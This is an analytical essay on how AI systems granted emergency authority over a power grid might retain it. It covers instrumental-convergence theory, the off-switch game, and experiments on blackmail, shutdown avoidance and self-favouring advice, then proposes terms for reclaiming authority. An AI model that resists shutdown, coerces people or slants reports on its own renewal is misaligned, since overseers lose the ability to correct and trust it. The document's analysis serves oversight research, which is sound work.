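### Why many goals favour staying in charge

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully. Omohundro's later note, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it has a reason to avoid being turned off. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in any advanced system unless its designers counteract them. He allows for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but thinks they matter little in practice.

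Suppose the grid company tells its system to minimize power cuts all winter. If the company takes back control of dispatch in December, the system can't prevent power cuts in January. If the system also predicts that the staff would do worse, keeping control becomes a way of following its instructions.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the argument. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, including self-preservation, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He applies this to goals that extend into the future. He also thinks software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy and more reason to protect its goals. If so, the grid system might accept a successor with the same goals but resist retraining that would change them.

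The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that an aim can be useful to achieve without being worth pursuing. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and works out which choices it would tend to make. He finds a bias towards keeping its desires, leaving less to chance, and having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. The bias towards having more choices later could still favour keeping authority, since a system that keeps control of dispatch will often have more options than one that has given it up.

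### How training could produce influence-seeking

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) explains how such a system could arise by accident. Machine learning searches through a vast number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence would also score well, because performing well is how it gains influence. Scores alone therefore cannot distinguish it from a system that simply does its job.

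Christiano, an AI safety researcher, says he does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence, but he finds it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, and few match what the developers intended, which makes the problem more likely. However, training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

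In Christiano's scenario, these systems first gain influence by being useful, for example by giving sensible policy advice so that people consult them more. Later, an automated law enforcement system might resist removal after people detect its bad behaviour. Christiano expects an unrecoverable failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society is least able to cope with the loss of its automated systems. Governments also delegate emergency powers at such times, so they might give AI systems the most authority when a failure would do the most damage. He reasons carefully about systems that did not exist in 2019, but he offers no measurements.

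### What the argument assumes

The argument applies only to a system with goals that outlast a single task. A program that works out the cheapest output for the next five minutes, then starts afresh, has no later goal to protect. A system with a standing instruction and a memory of past weeks might have such a goal. Thorstad (2026) adds in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying in control could help with one goal and conflict with another, so the system's behaviour would depend on how it weighs them.

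The system must also be able to predict its removal and act to prevent it. Current language models can reason about their upcoming replacement if it is mentioned in a prompt. A dispatch system with no access to the company's emails or planning documents might never receive that information, and could do little to prevent its removal if it could only send instructions to power stations.

Finally, the argument assumes that training does not remove the tendency. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar examined a model in which training does not constrain the system's goals in situations it has not met. For each lasting alternative to shutdown, their proof pairs every goal that favours shutdown in a new situation with an equally likely goal that favours the alternative, so with nine alternatives the chance that the system chooses shutdown is at most about one in ten. Thorstad replies that training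 does carry over to new situations. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes does not need a separate lesson about albino snakes, and current models also generalise, though imperfectly. His reply weakens the proof considerably, but a developer would still need to check that a habit of accepting shutdown carries over to an emergency.

Developers can also train against the tendency directly. Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. The agents learned this almost perfectly in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to extend the run. Thorstad objects that this training makes the agents less useful, because they extend the run only about half the time, even when a longer run would let them collect far more coins.

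### The off-switch game

A request to shut down also tells the system that somebody has seen a problem. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when this would lead a system to leave its off switch alone. Their system tries to do what is best for its operator but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the operator, propose the action and wait for a decision, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Its gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

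Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the value of the action to the operator, π(U) is the chance that the operator allows an action of that value, and E is the average over the system's beliefs about U.

Suppose the action is to go on running the grid for another year. The system thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that this is worth 10 to the company, and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −20, because of a fault the operator can see and the system cannot. If it bypasses the operator, the expected value is

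0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the system waits and the operator always decides correctly, the company gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, an expected value of 7. Letting the operator switch the system off therefore raises the expected value by 6.

The table shows what happens as the system becomes more confident, and when the operator makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time.

| System's confidence that continuing is good | Value of bypassing the operator | Value of waiting, perfect operator | Value of waiting, operator wrong 10% of the time | Error rate above which bypassing is better |
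|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

A system that is certain its action is right gains nothing by waiting for the operator's decision, and loses if the operator wrongly stops it. If the system is 95 per cent confident, an operator who errs one time in ten is slightly too unreliable to be worth waiting for. The table uses a constant error rate for simplicity, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. Their example of an operator too unreliable to have an off switch is a toddler travelling alone in a self-driving car. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result, that a system with a fallible operator will disable the switch unless the system is uncertain.

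After several successful years of delegation, the grid system would probably be more confident that it should continue, and dispatchers who no longer practise would make more mistakes. In the model, both changes weaken the system's reason to defer, even though it still aims only to serve the company.

Designers cannot solve this by making a system as uncertain as possible, because a system with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this trade-off gets worse when the system has more actions to choose from. They assume that the operator's decision is the system's only source of information. If the system could learn from other sources, it might have a reason to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. The game also gives no reason to expect that Christiano's influence-seeking systems would leave the switch alone, since they may not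 be trying to serve the operator at all.

### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

*Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in 2025, tested whether models would harm an employer to avoid being replaced. In one experiment, a model working for a fictional company learned from emails that a manager planned to shut it down, and also learned something it could use against him. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the manager in 96 per cent of runs, and several models from other companies did so in about 80 per cent.

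The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates do not predict how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. In a version that asked Claude to consider whether it was in a test, it tried coercion in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The artificial setting may therefore have made the model look safer than it would be in a situation it took to be real.

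In a second experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown and kept answering in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers instructed the models to accept shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

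Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the original instructions conflicted, because the models had to finish the problems and also accept a shutdown that would stop them. The company's researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same test and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when they made clear that shutdown took priority. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared when they told models that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to explain if the models valued survival for its own sake.

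But Omohundro's chess robot protects itself in order to play chess, and a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems behaves in much the same way. He never claimed that a system would value survival for its own sake. The objection therefore supports the view that resistance depends on the task, and that clear instructions can prevent it. People may not give clear instructions in an emergency. The grid company's duty director gave the system its authority by telephone, and probably did not explain whether restoring power or handing back control should take priority if the two conflicted.

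Thorstad also objects to drawing large conclusions from the maths experiment because it was one study of one harmless task, and most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. He accepts that some systems will resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks the evidence falls far short of showing that they would do so when the result would be a catastrophe. Keeping control of a power grid or a benefits system falls somewhere between a harmless task and a catastrophe, and neither experiment tested anything like it.

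### What nobody has observed

No public record up to October 2026 shows an AI system keeping public authority after an emergency against the wishes of the people who granted it. This is only weakly reassuring, because hardly any system has had the opportunity. YouTube's software and England's exam model, for example, could not make plans or predict their own removal.

AI agents have also taken serious unauthorised actions for reasons other than keeping authority. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. It reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. They evidently went far beyond their permission to pursue a task, but this is not evidence that they were trying to keep a position. OpenAI and Anthropic were also able to pause much of their systems'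 work that summer.

### Advice from a system on its own renewal

A system could also influence whether it keeps its authority without resisting anyone. Suppose the grid company's directors review automated dispatch every six months and ask the system to write the report. It has to estimate how many of its disconnections prevented a larger blackout, which depends on what would have happened without them. If it counts every doubtful case in its own favour, the report may be misleading even if each figure is defensible.

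This could happen even if the system did not seek influence. Christiano warns that machine learning is better at improving what people measure than what they care about. For example, it may be better at reducing reported crimes than actual crime. If the company trained its system partly on how satisfied directors were with its reports, the reports might become more reassuring while the grid stayed the same.

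*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give biased advice about their own replacement. The researchers gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios, each with test scores for a system already in use and for a replacement that was better by about 2 percentage points on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once in the role of the existing system and once as the replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when playing that system but recommended the new one when playing the replacement, so a model that looked only at the evidence would score zero.

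Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40 per cent. The scores ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4. Biased models often invented risks and switching costs when they played the existing system, then dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement. The bias was greatest when the two systems were close and either choice was easy to defend.

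It can be sensible to keep an old system when the improvement is small, so Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge as outsiders. In that role, the models increasingly favoured the replacement as the gap between the systems grew. The most biased models gave mostly the same advice in the roles of outsider and replacement, but different advice in the role of the existing system. The bias also persisted in six models when the existing system was more likely to write unsafe computer code, with scores in that test ranging from 31 to 78 per cent.

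The researchers then added a sentence to the instructions of two versions of one model, Qwen3-30B. One version reasons at length before it answers.

| Added instruction | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests before your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
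| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's starting score varied widely between runs, so its smaller changes may be due to chance. An explicit instruction to accept replacement had the largest effect on both versions, but the standard version still favoured itself in about a third of scenarios. Both versions objected less to a successor from the same model, which fits Bostrom's point about copies, but familiarity with how companies upgrade software could also explain this.

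The models may only have been playing their assigned role, and Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that they measured choices rather than motives. The bias matters more than the motive to a company that relies on the advice. A more important limit is that the alternative was always another model, so the experiment does not show how a system would advise on returning its work to people.

A low score doesn't prove that a model gives good advice either. In a further test with real models and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with weaker results. Such advice could lead a company to drop a system that worked well.

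Whether biased advice keeps a system in place also depends on how persuasive the advice is. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is good evidence of ability, but the systems in the study were assigned to persuade people and were not arguing for their own renewal. The directors of a grid company could also consult outage records and, as long as they still employed some, their own engineers.

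Even a modest influence on each review could have a large effect over many reviews. Suppose the directors would end the arrangement at one review in five if the reports were honest, but at only one in twenty if they were slanted. If the reviews were independent, the arrangement would have an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten of them with honest reports and a 60 per cent chance with slanted ones. Real reviews are not independent, but a system might still keep its authority for years in this way without disobeying anyone.

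Officials who hold emergency powers have often been the main source of information about how those powers are used. When Congress renewed the phone records law in 2011, for example, many members did not know how the government was using it. Rival departments, dissenting staff and opposition politicians can sometimes correct what officials report. An AI system has no colleagues who might leak its records, and if auditors use the same model, their audits may share its bias.

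An AI system is easier to check than an official in one respect. A company can give a model the same figures in several roles and compare the answers, as Migliarini and colleagues did, whereas a home secretary can't judge the same evidence again with no memory of holding the power. The method works only if the model behaves the same way after learning that it is being tested. Qwen's reasoning version scored lower after learning that it was in an evaluation, which is a reason to doubt that a model always will.

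## Terms of delegation that make authority easier to reclaim

People who hand over authority in an emergency can set terms for getting it back. Constitutions have contained such terms since ancient Rome. Some would suit an AI system, but others would need changes because software differs from a human official.

### The Roman dictator

The Roman Republic's two consuls could veto each other, which could leave the city without a clear command in a war. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how the Senate could ask the consuls to name a dictator with vast military and police powers. A consul could not name himself, so he had every reason to resist the idea unless the danger was real. The dictator depended on the Senate for money and had to leave office after six months. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years and writes that none of them broke the six-month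 limit.

In *Roman Dictatorship*, the legal theorist van den Berge calls this view of the rules untenable. He relies on the historian Marc de Wilde, who found that six of the 94 recorded dictators stayed well beyond six months, apparently without controversy. Some dictators also changed the structure of the government, which they supposedly had no right to do. In his view, the main restraint on them was *fides*, or good faith, which Romans treated as a legal, moral and religious duty. That restraint eventually failed too, when Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

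If Roman dictators gave up power mainly out of good faith, the Roman model offers less protection when the authority goes to software, which has no honour to lose. But the grid company can enforce a deadline, where Rome had to rely on the dictator to obey it, by making its control equipment reject the AI system's instructions after a set date.

The ban on naming oneself carries over more directly. It separated the people who declared an emergency from the person who would use the powers. At the grid company, neither a supplier who earns more from automated dispatch nor a manager whose bonus depends on the savings should decide whether the emergency continues. But outsiders know less about the grid and may have to rely on what insiders tell them.

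### Rising majorities

Ackerman thinks a modern state could not copy the Romans, because it would have to replace an experienced leader just as the crisis began. He proposes a *supermajoritarian escalator* for emergencies declared after terrorist attacks. During these emergencies, the government could detain suspects without the usual evidence. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. Further extensions would last two months each and need a majority of 60 per cent the first time, 70 the second and 80 from then on.

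Suppose a legislature has 100 members. At first 90 of them support the emergency, and six change their minds before each new vote.

| Vote | Votes needed | Votes that can block it | Members in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | 51 | 50 | 90 | Passes |
| After two months | 60 | 41 | 84 | Passes |
| After four months | 70 | 31 | 78 | Passes |
| After six months | 80 | 21 | 72 | Fails |

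The emergency ends after six months, although 72 members still want it. If a simple majority could renew the emergency every two months, it would last 14 months. The exact thresholds matter less than the principle, and the proposal's author wrote in The American Prospect that he had no stake in "these particular details".

The escalator makes an emergency easier to end than to continue. Under current American law, a president with the support of 34 senators can keep an emergency going, while under the escalator 21 members out of 100 could end one. Ackerman also expects it to make governments milder, because they would need their opponents' votes later. But it would also give them a stronger reason to hide mistakes, so he would give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents.

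The civil liberties lawyer David Cole doubts that legislators would use these powers well. In *The Priority of Morality* (2004), he points to the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires a president to withdraw troops from hostilities within 90 days unless Congress approves. Congress had acted to enforce that deadline only once. This is a serious objection, because the Resolution, like the escalator, is supposed to end the action if legislators do nothing, yet somebody still has to enforce the deadline.

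Cole also objects that the escalator, by letting a minority of 21 per cent end the emergency, assumes the danger will be short. He thinks a vote on the whole emergency does little for a person whom the government has wrongly detained. Judges had freed eleven of his clients, and he had failed to interest Congress in any of their cases. A household that an AI system wrongly disconnects would similarly need a way to challenge that decision, whatever the company decided about the system as a whole.

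Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, argue that even a few months is a long time. If attacks came every five years and each led to six months of emergency rule, the country would spend a tenth of its time under it. They also expect politicians to be tempted to use a ready-made emergency procedure, because after a bombing that killed a dozen people, few would dare tell the victims' families that it was not an emergency. They think counter-terrorism may need narrow, lasting powers rather than the broad, temporary ones the escalator provides.

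Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objects more generally that if the proposal is right about the problem, its solution can't work. For example, legislators who panic after an attack might also suspend the escalator. A constitution can make that difficult, but an ordinary statute can't, because a later majority can amend it.

South Africa has a simple version of the escalator. Parliament can approve a state of emergency by simple majority for 21 days and then for up to three months, but every later extension needs 60 per cent. When Ackerman wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats and could have met that threshold alone, but since the 2024 election it has held only 159.

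During the Covid-19 pandemic, however, the government never declared a state of emergency, so the 60 per cent rule never applied. It used an easier option, an ordinary disaster law that lets a minister extend a "state of disaster" a month at a time. Creamer Media's *National State of Disaster extended to April 15* (2022) reports an extension after 24 consecutive months. A company that strictly limited "emergency AI authority" could leave a similar gap if its managers were still free to grant the same permissions in a routine software update. The limits should therefore apply to the permission, whatever the company calls it.

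### Access that expires and evidence for renewing it

An expiry date on the AI system's access would stop temporary authority from continuing because nobody reviewed it. On that date, the system would go back to making recommendations unless the company renewed its permission. An expiry date of this kind is harder to ignore than the deadline in the War Powers Resolution, but an administrator could still defeat it by setting the access to renew automatically. The company could guard against this by requiring the board to approve each renewal before two people from different departments enter it.

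Expiry dates on software also cause accidents. In December 2018 an expired certificate in equipment made by Ericsson cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people on the British network O2. Expiry should therefore return the grid to a working arrangement that staff have already tried, and the company should have several weeks' warning. Otherwise the time limit could disable the emergency response. Schwab fears that some American states' limits on governors will do the same.

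A company board could require a larger majority each time it renews an AI's authority, but this would probably work less well than in a legislature. Ackerman relies on opposition parties that have their own reasons to resist the government. The directors of a grid company are colleagues who may all want the savings from automation, so eight votes out of nine might be easy to get. An energy regulator could take the opposition's place if longer extensions also needed its consent.

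Whoever votes on renewal needs evidence the system did not produce, since a model's advice on its own replacement may be biased in its favour. Engineers could use data from customers' meters to compare power cuts before and after automation. They could also have people run the grid on randomly chosen shifts and compare the results with the system's. Some information, such as the system's reasons for a disconnection, will still come only from its logs. A few dozen manual shifts would also provide little evidence about failures that happen once in ten years, so the engineers would need to simulate those.

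### A written grant and a person who can end it

If the company wrote down the duty director's telephoned permission within a day, it would have a record of which decisions the system could take, who had allowed it and when the permission ended. But the record can go out of date, and it covers only formal authority. To test effective authority, the company could insert a few bad recommendations among the system's own and count how many its staff catch, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners.

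The company should also name one person who can withdraw the authority at any time. If a committee is responsible, each member can wait for somebody else to act. The named person may still hesitate for fear of causing a power cut, and she could be blamed for a system she had no practical means of controlling.

European law already includes part of this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". High-risk systems include AI safety components in electricity supply, so the grid company's system might well qualify.

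These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them. They will now apply to systems of this kind from December 2027 and to AI in products such as machinery from August 2028. The stop button would let a person end automated dispatch, but Article 14 doesn't require the company to keep enough dispatchers to run the grid afterwards.

### Staff who can still do the work

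Regular manual work and a rehearsed handover would protect the company against the loss of skill that builds up over repeated extensions. In December 2015, for example, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours, because the equipment still had manual controls and people knew how to use them.

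Practice is expensive, though, and managers can reduce it to a formality. If the company runs the grid by hand only on mild nights, its staff will not be ready for a winter evening. Manual shifts on difficult days would be more useful but could cause power cuts, so the company would have to rehearse some situations in a simulator. Dispatchers would also have to practise with the current grid, including the home batteries.

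Aviation has the most developed rules on practice of this kind. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allowed, and it issued fuller guidance in 2022. The advice is not binding, but since 2019 airline pilots have had to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including flight with unreliable speed readings. Nearly all the pilots Casner and colleagues tested had trouble with that fault.

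It is unclear how much the advice changed everyday flying. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general reported that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots flew manually. The industry could presumably measure this, since it records almost every movement of its aircraft.

### Contracts that let a customer leave

Exit rights and portable data are meant to reduce a customer's dependence on a supplier. They let the customer end the contract, take its data in a format others can use, and require the supplier to help with the move. The National Health Service had several of these rights in its contract with Palantir, but a government review still found that four months was too short to change supplier. An exit right is of little use unless the customer has planned the move and has a replacement available.

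The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, deals with this problem more directly. When a technology supplier supports a critical function, the firm must have an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The firm must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service to another supplier or bring it back in-house. The Act does not cover grid companies, and it does not guarantee that people could take over, because a firm could comply by moving from one automated service to another.

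In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to avoid depending on a single AI supplier. Their contracts should cover clear pricing, knowledge transfer, and the portability of data and models. The memorandum applies to contracts that agencies have put out to bid since about October 2025. It exempts national security systems, which presumably include Maven.

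No published study appears to have measured whether any of these European or American rules helps organisations take back a function. It is too early to measure this for Article 14. The rules for financial firms would be easier to study, because a researcher could compare how often banks changed suppliers or brought services in-house, and how long it took, before and after January 2025. Lewis's finding that temporary American agencies were more likely to end than others gives some support to expiry dates, though politicians may have made those agencies temporary because they already expected to close them.

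### Sample terms for the blackout

The grid company could prepare terms like these before the next storm, so nobody has to write them during a blackout. The terms assume a board of nine directors.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Scope | The system may instruct power stations and batteries and may disconnect homes. A dispatcher must approve any disconnection of a hospital, or of more than 50,000 homes in an hour. |
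| Length | The duty director may grant this authority for seven days. The system then goes back to making recommendations. |
| Record and owner | The duty director writes down the grant within a day. The head of the control room, who receives no bonus from the savings, may withdraw it at any time. |
| Renewal | The board may extend the grant by two months at a time, with five votes for the first extension, six for the second, seven for the third and eight for each one after that. From the third extension, the regulator must also consent. |
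| Evidence | Engineers independent of the supplier report to the board before each vote, using meter data and the results of manual shifts. |
| Drills | The company keeps at least 20 qualified dispatchers. Each works one manual shift a month and practises a major failure in a simulator twice a year. |
| Return | Staff take over one region at a time during the last three days of the grant. The head of the control room may delay the return by 48 hours if the grid is unstable, and must tell the regulator why. |
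| Supplier | The company may leave with 60 days' notice and take its data in a usable format. The supplier must help with the move for a year. |

The drills would take up little of the grid's working time. With four dispatchers on each eight-hour shift, 20 dispatchers could each practise once a month if five of the month's roughly 90 shifts were run manually. If manual control uses 2 per cent more fuel, the drills would raise the annual fuel bill by about 0.1 per cent.

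### If the emergency drags on

Suppose the storm destroyed transmission lines that take 18 months to rebuild. Once the third extension ended, after about six months, the board would need eight votes to continue automated dispatch, so two directors could end it a year before the repairs were complete. This would cause few problems if the dispatchers could run the damaged grid with simple tools, but otherwise the two directors would be putting customers at risk, which is Cole's objection applied to a company.

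Poland's constitution is stricter, limiting an emergency to 90 days with a single 60-day extension. Ackerman objects that an emergency may outlast the limit, and that officials would then be tempted to break the law. A company would probably also ignore its terms of delegation if they required it to withdraw an AI's authority when doing so was unsafe.

One solution is to vote on each part of the authority separately. The directors might let the system keep coordinating batteries but return control over disconnections to the dispatchers. This would also answer some of the criticism from Tribe and Gudridge, because a narrow permission could last longer than a broad one. But a company could keep the whole arrangement through a series of small votes that each looked harmless.

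The company might also let the authority lapse and then declare a new emergency the next morning, which would need only the duty director's approval. Ackerman foresaw a similar trick and proposed that the required majority fall only gradually after an emergency ended, from 80 per cent to 70 after two months and so on. If the grid company used the same rule, the duty director could still act alone for a week in a new storm, but after that the board would need almost as many votes as before.

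The drills would protect the company even if every vote favoured renewal, because it would still have at least 20 dispatchers who had recently run the grid by hand.

### If the system does the job better

Suppose the independent engineers find after a year that automated dispatch saves customers 18,000 home-hours of power cuts, and simulations reveal no serious hidden risk. The emergency is over, so under the sample terms the authority should end. Ending it would expose customers to more power cuts, although the terms were meant to protect them.

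As Posner and Vermeule point out, a power can outlast its emergency without doing harm, so some delegations ought to become permanent. The terms should therefore include a way to make the authority permanent by an open decision. The company could apply to the regulator, publish the engineers' evidence and let customers, dispatchers and rival suppliers respond.

The decision to make a power permanent must be at least as hard to get as the next extension. If a two-month extension of automated dispatch needed eight directors but making it permanent needed only five, the five would make it permanent. The escalator has the same weakness wherever a legislature can turn emergency powers into ordinary law by simple majority, as the French parliament did in 2017.

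### What the terms would cost

The duty director could still act at once, so the first response would be no slower, but some later decisions would take longer. If demand suddenly exceeded supply, a dispatcher might need two minutes to approve the disconnection of 60,000 homes, and an unstable grid can collapse in that time. The company would need either a higher limit or its old automatic relays as a backup.

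Keeping 20 dispatchers at £80,000 each, mostly to supervise a machine, would also cost £1.6 million a year, or 16 pence for each of 10 million households. A national grid could easily afford this safeguard, but a small hospital or a town council could not afford it for every task it automated. They could share trained staff, or limit manual practice to the tasks where a failure would do the most harm.

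Prepared terms could also make managers quicker to delegate authority, as Tribe and Gudridge fear with a ready-made emergency procedure. A duty director with the form at hand may hand over control in an ordinary storm. The company could limit this by reporting every grant to the regulator, even those that last only a week, so that the regulator can see if they become frequent.
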